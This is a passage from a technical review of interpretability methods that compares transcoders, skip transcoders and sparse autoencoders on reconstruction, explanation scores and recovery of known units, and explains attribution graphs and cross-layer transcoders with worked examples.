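A plain transcoder with one active latent and no bias can output only a multiple of one decoder vector. If it outputs $(0, 0, 3, 0)$, the latent has a clear meaning, but the squared error is $1 + 4 + 0 + 1 = 6$. A latent that outputs $(1, 2, 3, -1)$ would remove the error on this token, but a date token with a different input would need a different latent. In a skip transcoder, the linear map halves the input and a single latent adds $(0, 0, 3, 0)$ on date tokens, so the error is zero.

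Real MLPs are less tidy, but the results fit the argument. On Pythia-160M, the skip connection cut the transcoder's loss increase from 1.23% to 0.73% with 32 active latents and from 1.46% to 0.59% with 64, in both cases below the SAE's. Explanation scores didn't fall, and fuzzing rose slightly, to 86.4 and 86.9. The skip transcoder with 32 active latents also had a lower loss increase than the SAE with 64 (0.73% compared with 0.79%), and its fuzzing score was almost 15 points higher. On this network, the skip connection removes the plain transcoder's trade-off between reconstruction and interpretability.

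The skip transcoder's extra parameters are unlikely to explain the improvement. Its linear map is a 768 by 768 matrix with about 590,000 entries, roughly 1% of the parameters already in a dictionary with 32,768 latents. An SAE can't use such a map, because its input and target are both the MLP's output, and the map could copy one to the other. The skip transcoder's lower loss therefore comes from the latents and the linear map, not the latents alone.

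A dense map can also improve squared error without bringing the network's predictions closer to the original ones. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only an MLP's most active neurons on each token and trained a linear map to correct the result. Adding a skip connection from the layer's input lowered the reconstruction error further but didn't lower the KL divergence from the original predictions. They had trained the correction partly on KL divergence, so the skip connection may have had little left to improve. The skip transcoders of Paulo and colleagues did improve the network's loss, although they were trained on squared error alone.

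### How far the results carry to larger networks

The evidence from Llama and Gemma is weaker than it looks in the table. Paulo and colleagues' loss increases for these two networks are all close to multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests that the evaluation rounded the losses coarsely. The difference on Llama, 1.50% against 1.00%, would then be a single rounding step. Layer by layer, the skip transcoder had a lower loss increase in five of Llama's eight tested layers and tied in the other three, but it explained more of the variance in all eight.

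The SAE on Gemma probably trained poorly. It explained only 17% to 22% of the variance in the four tested layers, compared with 67% to 82% for the skip transcoder and 58% to 93% for the SAEs on Llama. The skip transcoder's wide lead on Gemma is therefore little evidence of how well a good SAE would do. The Gemma SAE still increased loss by only 1% to 2%, because a network can lose much of one MLP's output without much harm. Its explanation scores for fuzzing and detection were also the highest of any SAE in the table. Scores from different networks aren't strictly comparable, but the poor reconstruction doesn't show in these scores.

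The skip transcoder's advantages in loss increase and fuzzing also don't vary together across networks. On Gemma, it has its largest advantage in loss increase, 1.07 percentage points, and its smallest in fuzzing, 4.1 points. On Pythia-410M, it leads by 11.1 points in fuzzing but by only 0.06 percentage points in loss increase. The lead in fuzzing is smaller on Llama and Gemma than on the two Pythia models, so it may shrink as networks grow. But the networks also differ in architecture and number of latents, and the Pythia dictionaries were trained on different text, so we can't tell from the table whether network size explains the difference.

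Paulo and colleagues recommend that researchers move from SAEs on MLP outputs to transcoders, preferably with a skip connection. Their further tests found no clear winner at detecting concepts from a few latents, or at avoiding cases where a general latent fails to activate where a more specific one does. They also suggest considering transcoders instead of residual-stream SAEs when training several dictionaries on one network, since residual-stream SAEs on neighbouring layers learn very similar latents. But their experiments did not include residual-stream SAEs, so the scores support only the first recommendation.

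*Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) focuses on skip transcoders because of these results. Shabalin, who co-wrote the earlier 2025 study, now seems less certain. He and Piotrowski write that SAEs on MLP outputs may be a more promising basis for attribution graphs, which map how latents influence one another on a single prompt, but they haven't tested this.

### Why the studies disagree about plain transcoders

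Like the 2025 study, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) found in *Gemma Scope* that plain transcoders increased the loss more than SAEs did. They released a large set of SAEs for Gemma 2 and one set of plain transcoders for the 2B model. They trained the transcoders the same way as their SAEs on MLP outputs, except for two details of the SAE recipe that assume the input and output lie in the same space, and compared the two at the same L0.

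| | Dunefsky and colleagues | Lieberum and colleagues | Paulo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks with plain transcoders | GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B | Gemma 2 2B | Pythia-160M |
| Sparsity method | L1 | JumpReLU | TopK |
| Training tokens | 60 million | at least 4 billion | 8 billion |
| Transcoders' loss compared with SAEs' | Equal or lower | Higher | Higher |

No network appears in more than one column, so differences between the networks could explain the disagreement. Lieberum and colleagues list this among four possible explanations for their result, suggesting that transcoders may work less well on larger or more modern networks, such as Gemma, whose MLPs are gated (each neuron's activation is the product of two terms). The other three are that JumpReLU may help SAEs more than it helps transcoders, that other details of training may favour SAEs, and that there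 may be an error in their transcoders or in the 2024 SAEs.

The Pythia-160M results show that a plain transcoder can score worse than an SAE even without a large network or gated MLPs. Pythia-160M is only slightly larger than GPT-2 small and has ordinary MLPs. A second team found the same ranking, which makes an error in the Gemma transcoders less likely. Of the four explanations, the sparsity method and training details now look the most plausible.

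The sparsity method could affect how transcoders compare with SAEs, though no one has tested this. An SAE on the MLP's output reads the vector it has to reconstruct, so it has all the information it needs to set the strength of each latent. A transcoder has to estimate those strengths from the MLP's input, which should give the SAE an advantage. However, an L1 penalty causes shrinkage in both kinds of dictionary, which may hide that advantage. It would then become visible with TopK or JumpReLU.

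Training also differed. Dunefsky and colleagues trained their SAEs on relatively little text, with a learning rate chosen for transcoders. They also didn't use resampling, which restarts dead latents, meaning those that have stopped activating. If more latents died in the SAEs than in the transcoders, the SAEs effectively had smaller dictionaries.

Dictionary size is a less likely cause. The 2024 dictionaries had 32 latents per dimension of the residual stream, and those for Pythia-160M in the table above had about 43. Within each study, SAEs and transcoders had the same number of latents, so a change in size would have to affect one kind much more than the other to reverse the ranking. Paulo and colleagues compared dictionaries with 32,768, 65,536 and 131,072 latents, and skip transcoders scored higher at every size.

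An SAE doesn't always reconstruct better than a transcoder, even though its input is the activation it reconstructs. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested both methods on a network whose MLP outputs are sums of a few known vectors, and the transcoder's reconstruction error was 3.8 times lower than the SAE's. The two comparisons with longer training are the better guide to ordinary language models, and they suggest that a plain transcoder increases the loss slightly more than an SAE on the same MLP's output.

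### Does the advantage come from where the dictionary reads?

The transcoders that scored higher than SAEs in 2025 differed from them both in their training task and in where in the model they read activations. Paulo and colleagues present the task as the important difference, but the location may explain part, or even most, of the increase in explanation scores.

The two studies together cover three of the four possible combinations:

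| | Must reproduce the MLP's input | Must reproduce the MLP's output |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the MLP's input | SAE in the 2024 rating | Transcoder in both studies |
| Reads the MLP's output | In neither study | SAE in the 2025 study |

In the 2024 rating, the two dictionaries had the same input but different targets, and their counts of interpretable latents were almost equal, at 41 and 38. In the 2025 study, the dictionaries had the same target but different inputs, and the transcoders scored about 10 points higher. If the target caused the advantage, one would expect to see it in the 2024 rating too. The choice of network doesn't explain the difference, because both studies include Pythia-410M. On that model, in the 2025 study, the skip transcoder's fuzzing score was 11 points higher than that of the SAE on MLP outputs.

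Where a latent reads from could plausibly matter because explanation scores depend only on when the latent is active. The MLP's input contains the current token and information that attention has gathered from earlier text, so a latent that reads the input can respond directly to something visible in the text. The MLP's output contains only what the layer adds, some of which concerns upcoming words. A latent that reads the output may therefore be active in passages that have little in common on the surface, and a description based on those passages will then score poorly.

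Shabalin and Piotrowski report a pattern that fits this explanation. In the later layers of many transcoders, about half of all activations come from latents whose encoder and decoder vectors both closely match those of one MLP neuron. Neurons also read the MLP's input, so a transcoder can imitate one by aligning an encoder vector with the neuron's input weights. An SAE on the output has to infer which neurons were active from the sum of their contributions. They found that such SAEs also contain latents that match neurons, but fewer of them.

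The 2024 rating doesn't settle the matter, however, because with only 50 latents on each side it could have missed a 10-point advantage. The rater also saw only the passages with the strongest activations. Paulo and colleagues found that explanations of SAE latents lose accuracy faster as activations get weaker, so the rating covered the range where a difference would be hardest to see. The SAE also had 16 single-token latents to the transcoder's 6, which suggests that the target affects which latents a dictionary learns, even when the place is the same.

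Neither study compared a transcoder with both kinds of SAE under the same conditions, so the role of the reading position remains an inference. A fairly simple direct test would be to train an SAE on the MLP's input, an SAE on its output and a transcoder, all with the same sparsity method, size and text, and run the same explanation tests on each. If the input SAE scored close to the transcoder, most of the transcoder's advantage would come from its reading position, but if it scored close to the output SAE, the advantage would come from the transcoder's training task.

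If latents are easy to explain because they read the MLP's input, then someone who only wants readable latents could train an SAE on that input instead of approximating the MLP. Tracing circuits would still require a transcoder, because it is the only one of the three dictionaries that connects the MLP's input to its output.

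## Do higher explanation scores show that the right units were found?

Transcoder latents are easier to explain than SAE latents, but a latent can be easy to explain even if the network uses nothing like it. To check whether a dictionary has found the right units, researchers would have to know those units, and nobody knows them for an ordinary language model. Researchers can instead build a network whose units are known in advance. They can also run the usual scoring on random networks or random dictionaries, where there is little to find, and see whether the scores drop.

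### A network with known units

*Sparse Transformer* describes a five-layer network trained on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. Each of its MLP layers has 8,192 neurons, but only the 8 most active neurons on each token contribute to the output:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = V_{\text{out}}\,\text{TopK}\big(\text{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}\,x)\big)$$

Every neuron has a key vector $k_i$ (its row of $V_{\text{in}}$), which determines when it is active, and a value vector $v_i$ (its column of $V_{\text{out}}$), which it adds to the residual stream. The MLP's output is therefore a sum of a few vectors from a large fixed set, which is the structure assumed in dictionary learning.

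Most of these neurons also have a clear meaning. One activates on verbs for planning, another on the moral at the end of a story, and another on loud noises. GPT-4o-mini described 100 random neurons and then used the descriptions to predict whether new passages would activate them. It was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in an ordinary network with the same loss.

The researchers trained a TopK transcoder and a TopK SAE on the middle layer. Both had 8,192 latents with 8 active at a time, the same numbers as the MLP itself, and both had to reproduce the MLP's output. The researchers then measured recovery by mean-max cosine similarity (MMCS). With $u_1, \dots, u_N$ for the true vectors and $r_1, \dots, r_D$ for the learned ones:

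$$\text{MMCS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{j}\, \cos(u_i, r_j)$$

This score is calculated by finding the learned vector most similar to each true vector, then averaging those similarities. A score of 1 means that the dictionary contains every true direction. A dictionary of 8,192 random vectors in 256 dimensions would score about 0.24, which is the average cosine between a true vector and the closest random one.

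The transcoder's decoder vectors matched the true value vectors at 0.709, compared with 0.465 for the SAE's. The transcoder also had the lower reconstruction error (0.01 compared with 0.038), so here the dictionary that reconstructed better also recovered the units better. The transcoder's encoder vectors matched the true key vectors at 0.564. The SAE can't recover the keys because it doesn't receive the MLP's input.

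An MMCS of 0.709 is still well short of full recovery, and the average doesn't show how the errors are spread across units. Suppose the true vectors are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. A dictionary containing $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$ has an MMCS of 0.8, although both of its latents mix the two units. A dictionary containing $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$ recovers one unit exactly but has an MMCS of only 0.5. MMCS also ignores latents that match no neuron.

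### Was the network too convenient for transcoders?

The test network's MLP has almost the same formula as a TopK transcoder, so a transcoder could reach zero error by copying the neurons, which it couldn't do with an ordinary MLP.

*Sparse Transformer* answers this objection in two ways. The network suits the SAE too, because the outputs really are sparse sums and the SAE's decoder could hold exactly the true value vectors. The researchers also repeated the comparison with 4 and 16 active latents, with BatchTopK, and with a Matryoshka design, in which smaller dictionaries nested inside the full one must each reconstruct the target on their own. None of these transcoders has exactly the MLP's form. The results are averages over three training runs:

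| Sparsity method, active latents | Transcoder error | SAE error | Transcoder match to value vectors | SAE match to value vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 8 | 0.009 | 0.036 | 0.709 | 0.464 |
| TopK, 4 | 0.024 | 0.068 | 0.661 | 0.378 |
| TopK, 16 | 0.007 | 0.025 | 0.720 | 0.469 |
| BatchTopK, 8 | 0.010 | 0.045 | 0.701 | 0.411 |
| Matryoshka, 8 | 0.036 | 0.053 | 0.559 | 0.365 |

The transcoder won every comparison, so its advantage doesn't depend on an exact match. But the reply is only partly convincing, because all these transcoders still decide whether a latent is active in nearly the same way as the network does, by taking a dot product with the MLP's input. The SAE has to infer this from the MLP's output. If one of its encoder vectors equals the value vector $v_i$, and $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$, the dot product with the output $y$ is

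$$v_i \cdot y = a_i \lVert v_i \rVert^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} a_j\, (v_i \cdot v_j)$$

The sum on the right is interference from the other active neurons. With 8,192 value vectors in 256 dimensions, many overlap, so an inactive neuron can look active. The SAE's decoder could be exactly right, but its encoder has no equally simple solution. The transcoder's better recovery may therefore come from reading the MLP's input instead of its output, which could also be a reason for its higher explanation scores on ordinary networks.

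If the superposition hypothesis is right, an ordinary MLP approximates a much wider sparse one, so the test network is less of a special case than it seems. The researchers trained an ordinary MLP layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate their sparse layer, and it reached an error of 0.078. This shows that a small dense layer can approximate a wide sparse one, but not that the layers of real language models do.

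The test also covers only one layer of a very small network, and the researchers set the number of latents to the true number of neurons. Nobody knows the right number of latents for a real model. A dictionary that is too small has to merge units, and one that is too large can split them. The test doesn't show which type of dictionary works better in either case.

The test also leaves out the most direct comparison, because the researchers give explanation scores for the network's own neurons but not for the latents of the SAE or the transcoder. It therefore connects recovery with reconstruction but doesn't show whether the latents that match true neurons are also the easiest to explain.

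### When good reconstruction goes with poor recovery

Reconstruction is not a reliable guide to recovery either, because a transcoder and an SAE with similar error can differ widely in how well they recover the true vectors. In the table above, the transcoder with 4 active latents and the SAE with 16 have almost the same error, 0.024 and 0.025, but they match the true vectors at 0.661 and 0.469. Within each kind of dictionary, lower error does mostly go with better recovery.

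Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found a larger gap using artificial data in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. Three of them also built the five-layer test network. The team drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and generated each activation as a sum of about 20 of them. They trained four SAE designs, each with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, and counted a direction as recovered if its cosine similarity with at least one decoder vector was above 0.8.

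When every direction was equally frequent, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 directions. BatchTopK recovered 3, while the TopK SAE recovered 99.9%.

In a more realistic version, some directions were active in one sample out of 16 and others in one out of 300,000. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. This failure matters less to someone who mainly cares about common concepts, because at these frequencies the top 8% of directions account for about 55% of all activations, and the top 43% for almost 99%. But a researcher looking for a rare concept would probably not find it, and couldn't tell from the explained variance that it was missing.

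Results on artificial data can also be misleading. The TopK SAE recovered nearly all the directions when they were equally frequent, but a TopK SAE matched the neurons of the five-layer network at only 0.464. Korznikov and colleagues also found that TopK's advantage in the artificial test didn't carry over to activations from a real language model.

### Latents that can only be on or off

Many latents have a clear meaning only when they are strongly active. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* gives the example of a skip transcoder latent. In the top 70% of its activation range, this latent is active in documentation text inside Python code, but its weaker activations occur in all sorts of contexts. The exact strength of a dictionary's latents could thus contain information that nobody can interpret.

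Belrose and Shabalin, who had worked on the 2025 transcoder comparison, tried to prevent this together with Quirke. They set every active latent to exactly 1:

$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{Binarise}\big[\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})\big] + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_{\text{dec}}$$

They trained binary and ordinary skip transcoders on two small language models, SmolLM2-135M and SmolLM2-1.7B, and scored explanations for 100 latents in each of four layers. On the smaller model, they trained every version three times and varied $k$.

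On the smaller network, the binary latents had fuzzing scores at least as high as the ordinary ones in every layer and for every $k$. But substituting them for the original activations increased the network's loss more, just as the more explainable dictionary did in the comparison of plain transcoders with SAEs.

The ranking often reversed when the researchers weighted each latent's score by how often the latent is active. If latent $i$ has score $s_i$ and is active on a share $p_i$ of tokens, a weighted average is

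$$\bar{s}_{\text{weighted}} = \frac{\sum_i p_i\, s_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

Suppose nine latents are each active on 1% of tokens and score 0.9, while a tenth is active on half of all tokens and scores 0.5. The plain average is 0.86, but the average weighted by how often each latent is active is 0.56. A dictionary whose latents all score 0.8 would do worse on the plain average but much better on the weighted one.

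The binary transcoders did contain latents like the tenth one. In layer 9 of the smaller network, one such latent was active on more than half of all tokens, in no recognisable pattern, while no ordinary latent was active on more than 10%. The researchers suspect that the information from weak activations moved into these very frequent latents. They take this as a sign that some polysemanticity may be impossible to remove, though they say they can't prove it.

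On the larger network, weighting did not reverse the ranking:

| Score on SmolLM2-1.7B, $k$ = 32 | Binary | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, all latents equal | 0.880 | 0.779 |
| Detection, all latents equal | 0.839 | 0.670 |
| Fuzzing, weighted by frequency | 0.801 | 0.658 |
| Detection, weighted by frequency | 0.702 | 0.670 |

These are F1 scores, which combine the share of "active" answers that are correct with the share of active passages that the scorer finds. They aren't comparable with the percentages of correct answers in other studies. With equal numbers of active and inactive passages, a scorer that always answered "active" would get an F1 of 0.667. Three of the four scores for ordinary latents are close to that.

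The binary transcoder's lead in detection shrinks from 0.169 to 0.032 with weighting, and each figure comes from a single training run. The researchers don't recommend binary dictionaries for most purposes, which seems right because these dictionaries have higher loss. But the researchers' statement that the gain in interpretability cancels out is based on the smaller network. Comparisons between SAEs and transcoders could reverse in the same way if one kind has more very frequent latents that are hard to explain.

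The same study contains two further reasons to doubt that a high score identifies a unit of the network's computation. One binary latent, whose description was about the verb "search" and its variants, had perfect fuzzing and detection scores, even though it stays off for some uses of "search" in the passages that activate it. It could still score perfectly because the inactive passages came from random text, where the word is rare.

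The researchers also grouped the latents of one binary transcoder by fuzzing score, so that each group was active about equally often, and switched off one group at a time. Nearly all groups had the same effect on the network's loss, except for two with very high scores, which had a larger effect. Over most of the range, a latent's explanation score was almost unrelated to its importance to the network.

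### Explanation scores on untrained networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a score that measures learned concepts should be much lower on it. Heap and colleagues tested this with TopK SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained networks with several random versions:

- The original weights at the start of training.
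- New random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones.
- The same kind of random weights, but with the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token when it enters the network.

They also needed a control with nothing to explain, so they gave the trained network a new random vector for every token. The same word therefore looked different each time it appeared.

They scored 100 latents per SAE by fuzzing, using the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that the scorer ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so chance is again 0.5. On Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. Training the SAEs on ten times more text didn't change the pattern in the smaller models where they tried it.

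The scores did separate trained from random networks better when the networks were small. Similarly, Bricken and others had earlier found a clear difference for single-layer networks. But the overlap on the largest network is more relevant today, since researchers mostly want to interpret large models.

Random networks can have explainable latents because they still turn each token into its own pattern of activity, which an SAE can learn to detect. One latent from a randomised Pythia-6.9B responded to the token "Stark" rather than to a concept that the network had learned. It was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark".

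To distinguish such latents from more abstract ones, the researchers measured the entropy of each latent's activations across tokens. The entropy is zero if a latent is active on a single token and grows as its activity spreads over more tokens. It rose from layer to layer in trained networks but generally stayed low in random ones. Only the trained network had latents that were active on many tokens and still had accurate explanations.

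This measure could also help to compare SAEs and transcoders, because the SAE in the human rating by Dunefsky and colleagues had more single-token latents than the transcoder. Such latents are easy to explain, so the average score may understate the advantage of transcoders. However, the SAE in that rating was applied to the MLP's input rather than its output.

The explanation scores were also similar when the dictionary was much too small. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-1B with only twice as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions and 4 latents active at a time. These SAEs had clearly worse explained variance and loss recovered than the normal SAEs, but their explanation scores were about the same.

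### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues randomized parts of the dictionary instead of the network. They trained SAEs on the residual streams of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, with 32 latents per dimension, and compared them with SAEs whose decoder or encoder vectors stayed at their random starting values. In a milder version, called soft-frozen, the decoder vectors could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values.

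The researchers based the milder version on an observation about normal training. After 5% of the training steps, one SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, yet most of its decoder vectors had hardly moved. They suspected that SAEs perform well mainly by combining nearly random directions effectively.

For BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 on Gemma, the average explanation score was 0.88 for the soft-frozen SAE and 0.90 for the fully trained one. Each score comes from 200 latents and a single run. The gap is barely larger than 0.016, which Chanin gives as the smallest difference that can distinguish two single runs. Explained variance separated the two SAEs better, at 0.785 for the soft-frozen SAE and 0.852 for the fully trained one. It was lower with a frozen decoder (0.570) and with a frozen encoder (0.475).

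The soft-frozen result is less damaging than it sounds, for reasons that follow from the design. A cosine of 0.8 leaves a lot of freedom. If $w_0$ is the random starting vector and $d$ is any direction at right angles to it, the rule allows

$$w = 0.8\, w_0 + 0.6\, d$$

This vector has a cosine of 0.6 with $d$. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with a given direction. A soft-frozen decoder vector can't point exactly at a concept, but it can point much closer to one than a random vector typically does.

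More importantly, the soft-frozen SAE's encoder could train freely, and explanation scores test only the encoder, so one would expect the score to barely change.

The frozen encoder is the better control for explanation scores, and scores did fall with it. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, while the fully trained SAE averaged 0.90. Explanation scores can therefore distinguish a random encoder from a trained one, at least on average, but a good score doesn't validate an individual latent, since that 30% scored fairly well with random encoder vectors.

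### What is missing for transcoders

Neither Heap and colleagues nor Korznikov and colleagues ran their controls on transcoders. Korznikov and colleagues write that their method would work for transcoders and crosscoders, but they don't claim that the gaps they measured would be the same. Neither study therefore provides a random baseline for the lead of about 10 points that Paulo and colleagues found for transcoders over SAEs on MLP outputs.

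The MLP's input carries the identity of the current token even in a random network, so a transcoder could find explainable latents without any learned computation to imitate. If researchers trained both kinds of dictionary on a randomised Pythia-160M and the transcoder still led by 10 points, its lead on the trained network would be weak evidence that transcoders find better units.

Freezing the encoders at random values would test more directly whether explanation scores depend on which activations the encoders read. Training could then change when a latent is active only by adjusting its threshold. If latents computed from the MLP's input still got better explanations than latents computed from its output, the difference would have to come mostly from which activations the encoders read.

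## Which scores matter for tracing circuits, and do they follow reconstruction?

Tracing a circuit means finding out how latents affect one another and the output. Reconstruction error and explanation scores don't measure this, so researchers also use two scores, replacement and completeness, which they calculate from a graph of the latents active on one prompt. A lower reconstruction error usually goes with a better graph among dictionaries of the same design, but the link is much weaker across designs. For example, skip connections lower the error without reliably improving the graph, and cross-layer transcoders seem to produce better graphs mainly because their paths are shorter, rather than because they reconstruct better.

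### Direct links between latents

A fixed number links two transcoder latents, but not two SAE latents on either side of an MLP, because the MLP's neurons lie between them. Let latent $s$ have strength $a_s$ and decoder vector $d_s$, and let latent $t$ have encoder vector $e_t$. For small changes, the effect of $s$ on $t$ is

$$\text{SAEs: } a_s\, e_t^{\top} W_2\, G(x)\, W_1 d_s \qquad\qquad \text{transcoder: } a_s\, e_t^{\top} d_s$$

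$W_1$ and $W_2$ are the MLP's own weights. In an MLP with ReLU, $G(x)$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one, so it changes from text to text.

Suppose $s$ adds 2 to the input of one neuron. If everything else adds up to −3, the neuron stays off with or without $s$, and nothing reaches $t$ through it. If everything else adds up to 1, the neuron's output rises from 1 to 3, so the full 2 gets through. A transcoder avoids this problem because its latents replace the neurons.

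Two other nonlinear steps remain in a transformer. Attention patterns determine how much each token takes from earlier ones, and normalisation divides the residual stream by its size before each layer reads it. Ameisen and colleagues record both on the prompt they are studying and hold them fixed, which makes the effects between latents linear, even across tokens. But their method traces what attention carries from one token to another, not why it draws on those tokens. In one example, a network completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The word "National" has very little influence in their graph, and they suspect it matters mainly by affecting the attention patterns.

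### Cross-layer transcoders and the replacement model

A set of per-layer transcoders (PLTs), one for each MLP, would be enough to draw such links through a whole network. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) instead. With $x^{\ell}$ for the residual stream that the latents of layer $\ell$ read, $a^{\ell}$ for their activations and $y^{\ell}$ for the MLP's output at that layer:

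$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

The CLT's output for layer 3 is therefore a sum over active latents from layers 1, 2 and 3. All the layers train together on one loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell}\lVert \hat{y}^{\ell}-y^{\ell}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_{\ell}\sum_{i}\tanh\!\big(c\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\rVert\,a_i^{\ell}\big)$$

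Here $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ is all of a latent's decoder vectors joined into one vector, and $c$ is a constant. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a latent that writes strongly to ten layers adds at most $\lambda$ to the penalty, the same limit as for a latent that writes to one. A CLT therefore incurs little penalty for detecting something once, early on, and writing the consequences to many layers.

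Each latent needs a decoder vector for every layer it writes to. Most of the comparisons by Ameisen and colleagues use a small 18-layer research model, 18L, which has MLPs in 17 of its layers. A CLT for 18L has $17 \times 18 / 2 = 153$ decoder matrices, whereas a set of PLTs has 17. With the same number of latents, the CLT therefore has nine times as many decoder parameters.

A replacement model is the network with every MLP output replaced by the CLT's reconstruction. Paulo and colleagues measured loss increases by patching one layer at a time. Replacing every layer is a much harder test, because each layer receives an input already changed by the errors of earlier layers. The largest CLT for 18L, with 10 million latents, had an average reconstruction error of about 11.5% and an L0 of 88, but its replacement model chose the same next token as the original network on only 50% of the test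 prompts.

Ameisen and colleagues tested only on tokens that the original network predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. This excludes the easy cases, so the match on ordinary text would probably be higher. PLTs matched the network less often than CLTs with the same number of latents.

A model that is wrong half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular prediction, so Ameisen and colleagues build a *local* replacement model for each prompt. It adds the reconstruction errors back in as constants and keeps the original attention patterns and normalisation, so its output on that prompt exactly matches the network's. Because the construction guarantees this match, it is not evidence that the two models work the same way inside.

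### The attribution graph

An attribution graph represents the local replacement model on one prompt. It has four kinds of node: the input tokens, the active latents at each token, the reconstruction errors at each layer and token, and the possible next tokens. An edge is the direct effect of one node on another. If $d_s^{\ell}$ is the vector that latent $s$ writes to layer $\ell$, and latent $t$ reads at layer $\ell_t$ on the same token, the edge without attention is

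$$A_{s\to t} = a_s \Big(\sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} d_s^{\ell}\Big)\cdot e_t$$

In the invented example with Polish surnames, a latent with strength 5 wrote $(0,0,1)$ and contributed 4 to a later latent with encoder vector $(0, 0.6, 0.8)$. In a CLT, the same latent might also write $(0,1,0)$ to the second layer and $(0,0,1)$ to the third. The three outputs sum to $(0,1,2)$, so the edge to a fourth-layer latent with the same encoder vector is $5 \times (0.6 + 1.6) = 11$. Effects through attention add further terms. The edges into each latent sum exactly to its activation before the threshold.

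Error nodes represent whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct. They have no incoming edges, so a researcher who traces a path back to one can't trace it any further.

The graph for "DAG" has three main paths, one from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Latents for each word activate latents that promote its first letter, and these activate latents that promote "DAG".

Reading a circuit from the fixed numbers that link latents, without looking at individual prompts, can mislead because these numbers exist for every pair, including pairs that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues checked a sample of latents on about 150 million tokens and found that many of the largest positive links joined latents that were never active at the same time. Such links probably have no effect on what the network does. Weighting the links by how often both latents are active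 made the strongest ones easier to interpret, but it also moved up some links whose fixed number was tiny. A graph for one prompt avoids most of this problem because it contains only active latents.

### Replacement and completeness

Both scores measure how much of a graph consists of error nodes. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, write out the formulas, following Ameisen and colleagues. They first turn the edges into shares. The share of node $v$'s input that comes from node $u$ is

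$$p_{u\to v} = \frac{|A_{u\to v}|}{\sum_{u'} |A_{u'\to v}|}$$

Because of the absolute values, an edge that suppresses a latent counts as much as one that activates it. The output then gets a weight of 1, and every other node gets a weight $w_u = \sum_v p_{u\to v}\,w_v$, which is its total influence on the output over all paths. If $f_v$ is the share of a node's input that doesn't come from errors, the scores are

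$$\text{replacement} = \sum_{u \,\in\, \text{tokens}} w_u, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_v w_v\, f_v}{\sum_v w_v}$$

The sums in the completeness score run over the output and the latents, since the other nodes have no inputs.

A graph with two latents, A and B, shows the difference. The output gets 0.8 of its input from B and 0.2 from an error node. B gets 0.5 of its input from A and 0.5 from an error node. A gets all of its input from the input tokens.

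| Node | Weight $w$ | Share not from errors $f$ | $w \times f$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Latent B | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Latent A | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Total | 2.2 | | 1.6 |

Completeness is $1.6 / 2.2 \approx 0.73$. Replacement is $0.8 \times 0.5 \times 1 = 0.40$, because only the path from the tokens through A and B to the output is error-free. A latent with half its input explained still adds to the completeness score, but only error-free paths add to the replacement score.

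The total weight of 2.2 has a meaning of its own. If one traces the influence on the output backwards until all of it has reached a token or an error, 0.2 of it stops after one step, 0.4 after two and 0.4 after three, for an average of 2.2 steps. Completeness is the share that avoids an error on an average step. It follows from the definitions that

$$\text{replacement} = 1 - (\text{average steps}) \times (1 - \text{completeness})$$

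which in the example gives $1 - 2.2 \times 0.273 = 0.40$. A dictionary can thus raise its replacement score by making smaller errors at each step or by needing fewer steps. Only the first of these is a gain in reconstruction.

### Why cross-layer transcoders score higher

Ameisen and colleagues compared CLTs and PLTs with 10 million latents each on 18L. They averaged the graph scores over 260 prompts and found that moving from PLTs to CLTs improved them more than any other change they made, including larger dictionaries. They also give figures for individual graphs:

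| Figure | Prompt | CLT | PLTs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average path length | A capital-city analogy | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Completeness | "Examiner interviews are available via", completed with "telephone" | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement | The same prompt about examiners | 0.61 | 0.37 |

The path length and the two scores are each measured on a single graph, not averaged over prompts. The path length is an average over the paths in its graph from the input tokens to the output.

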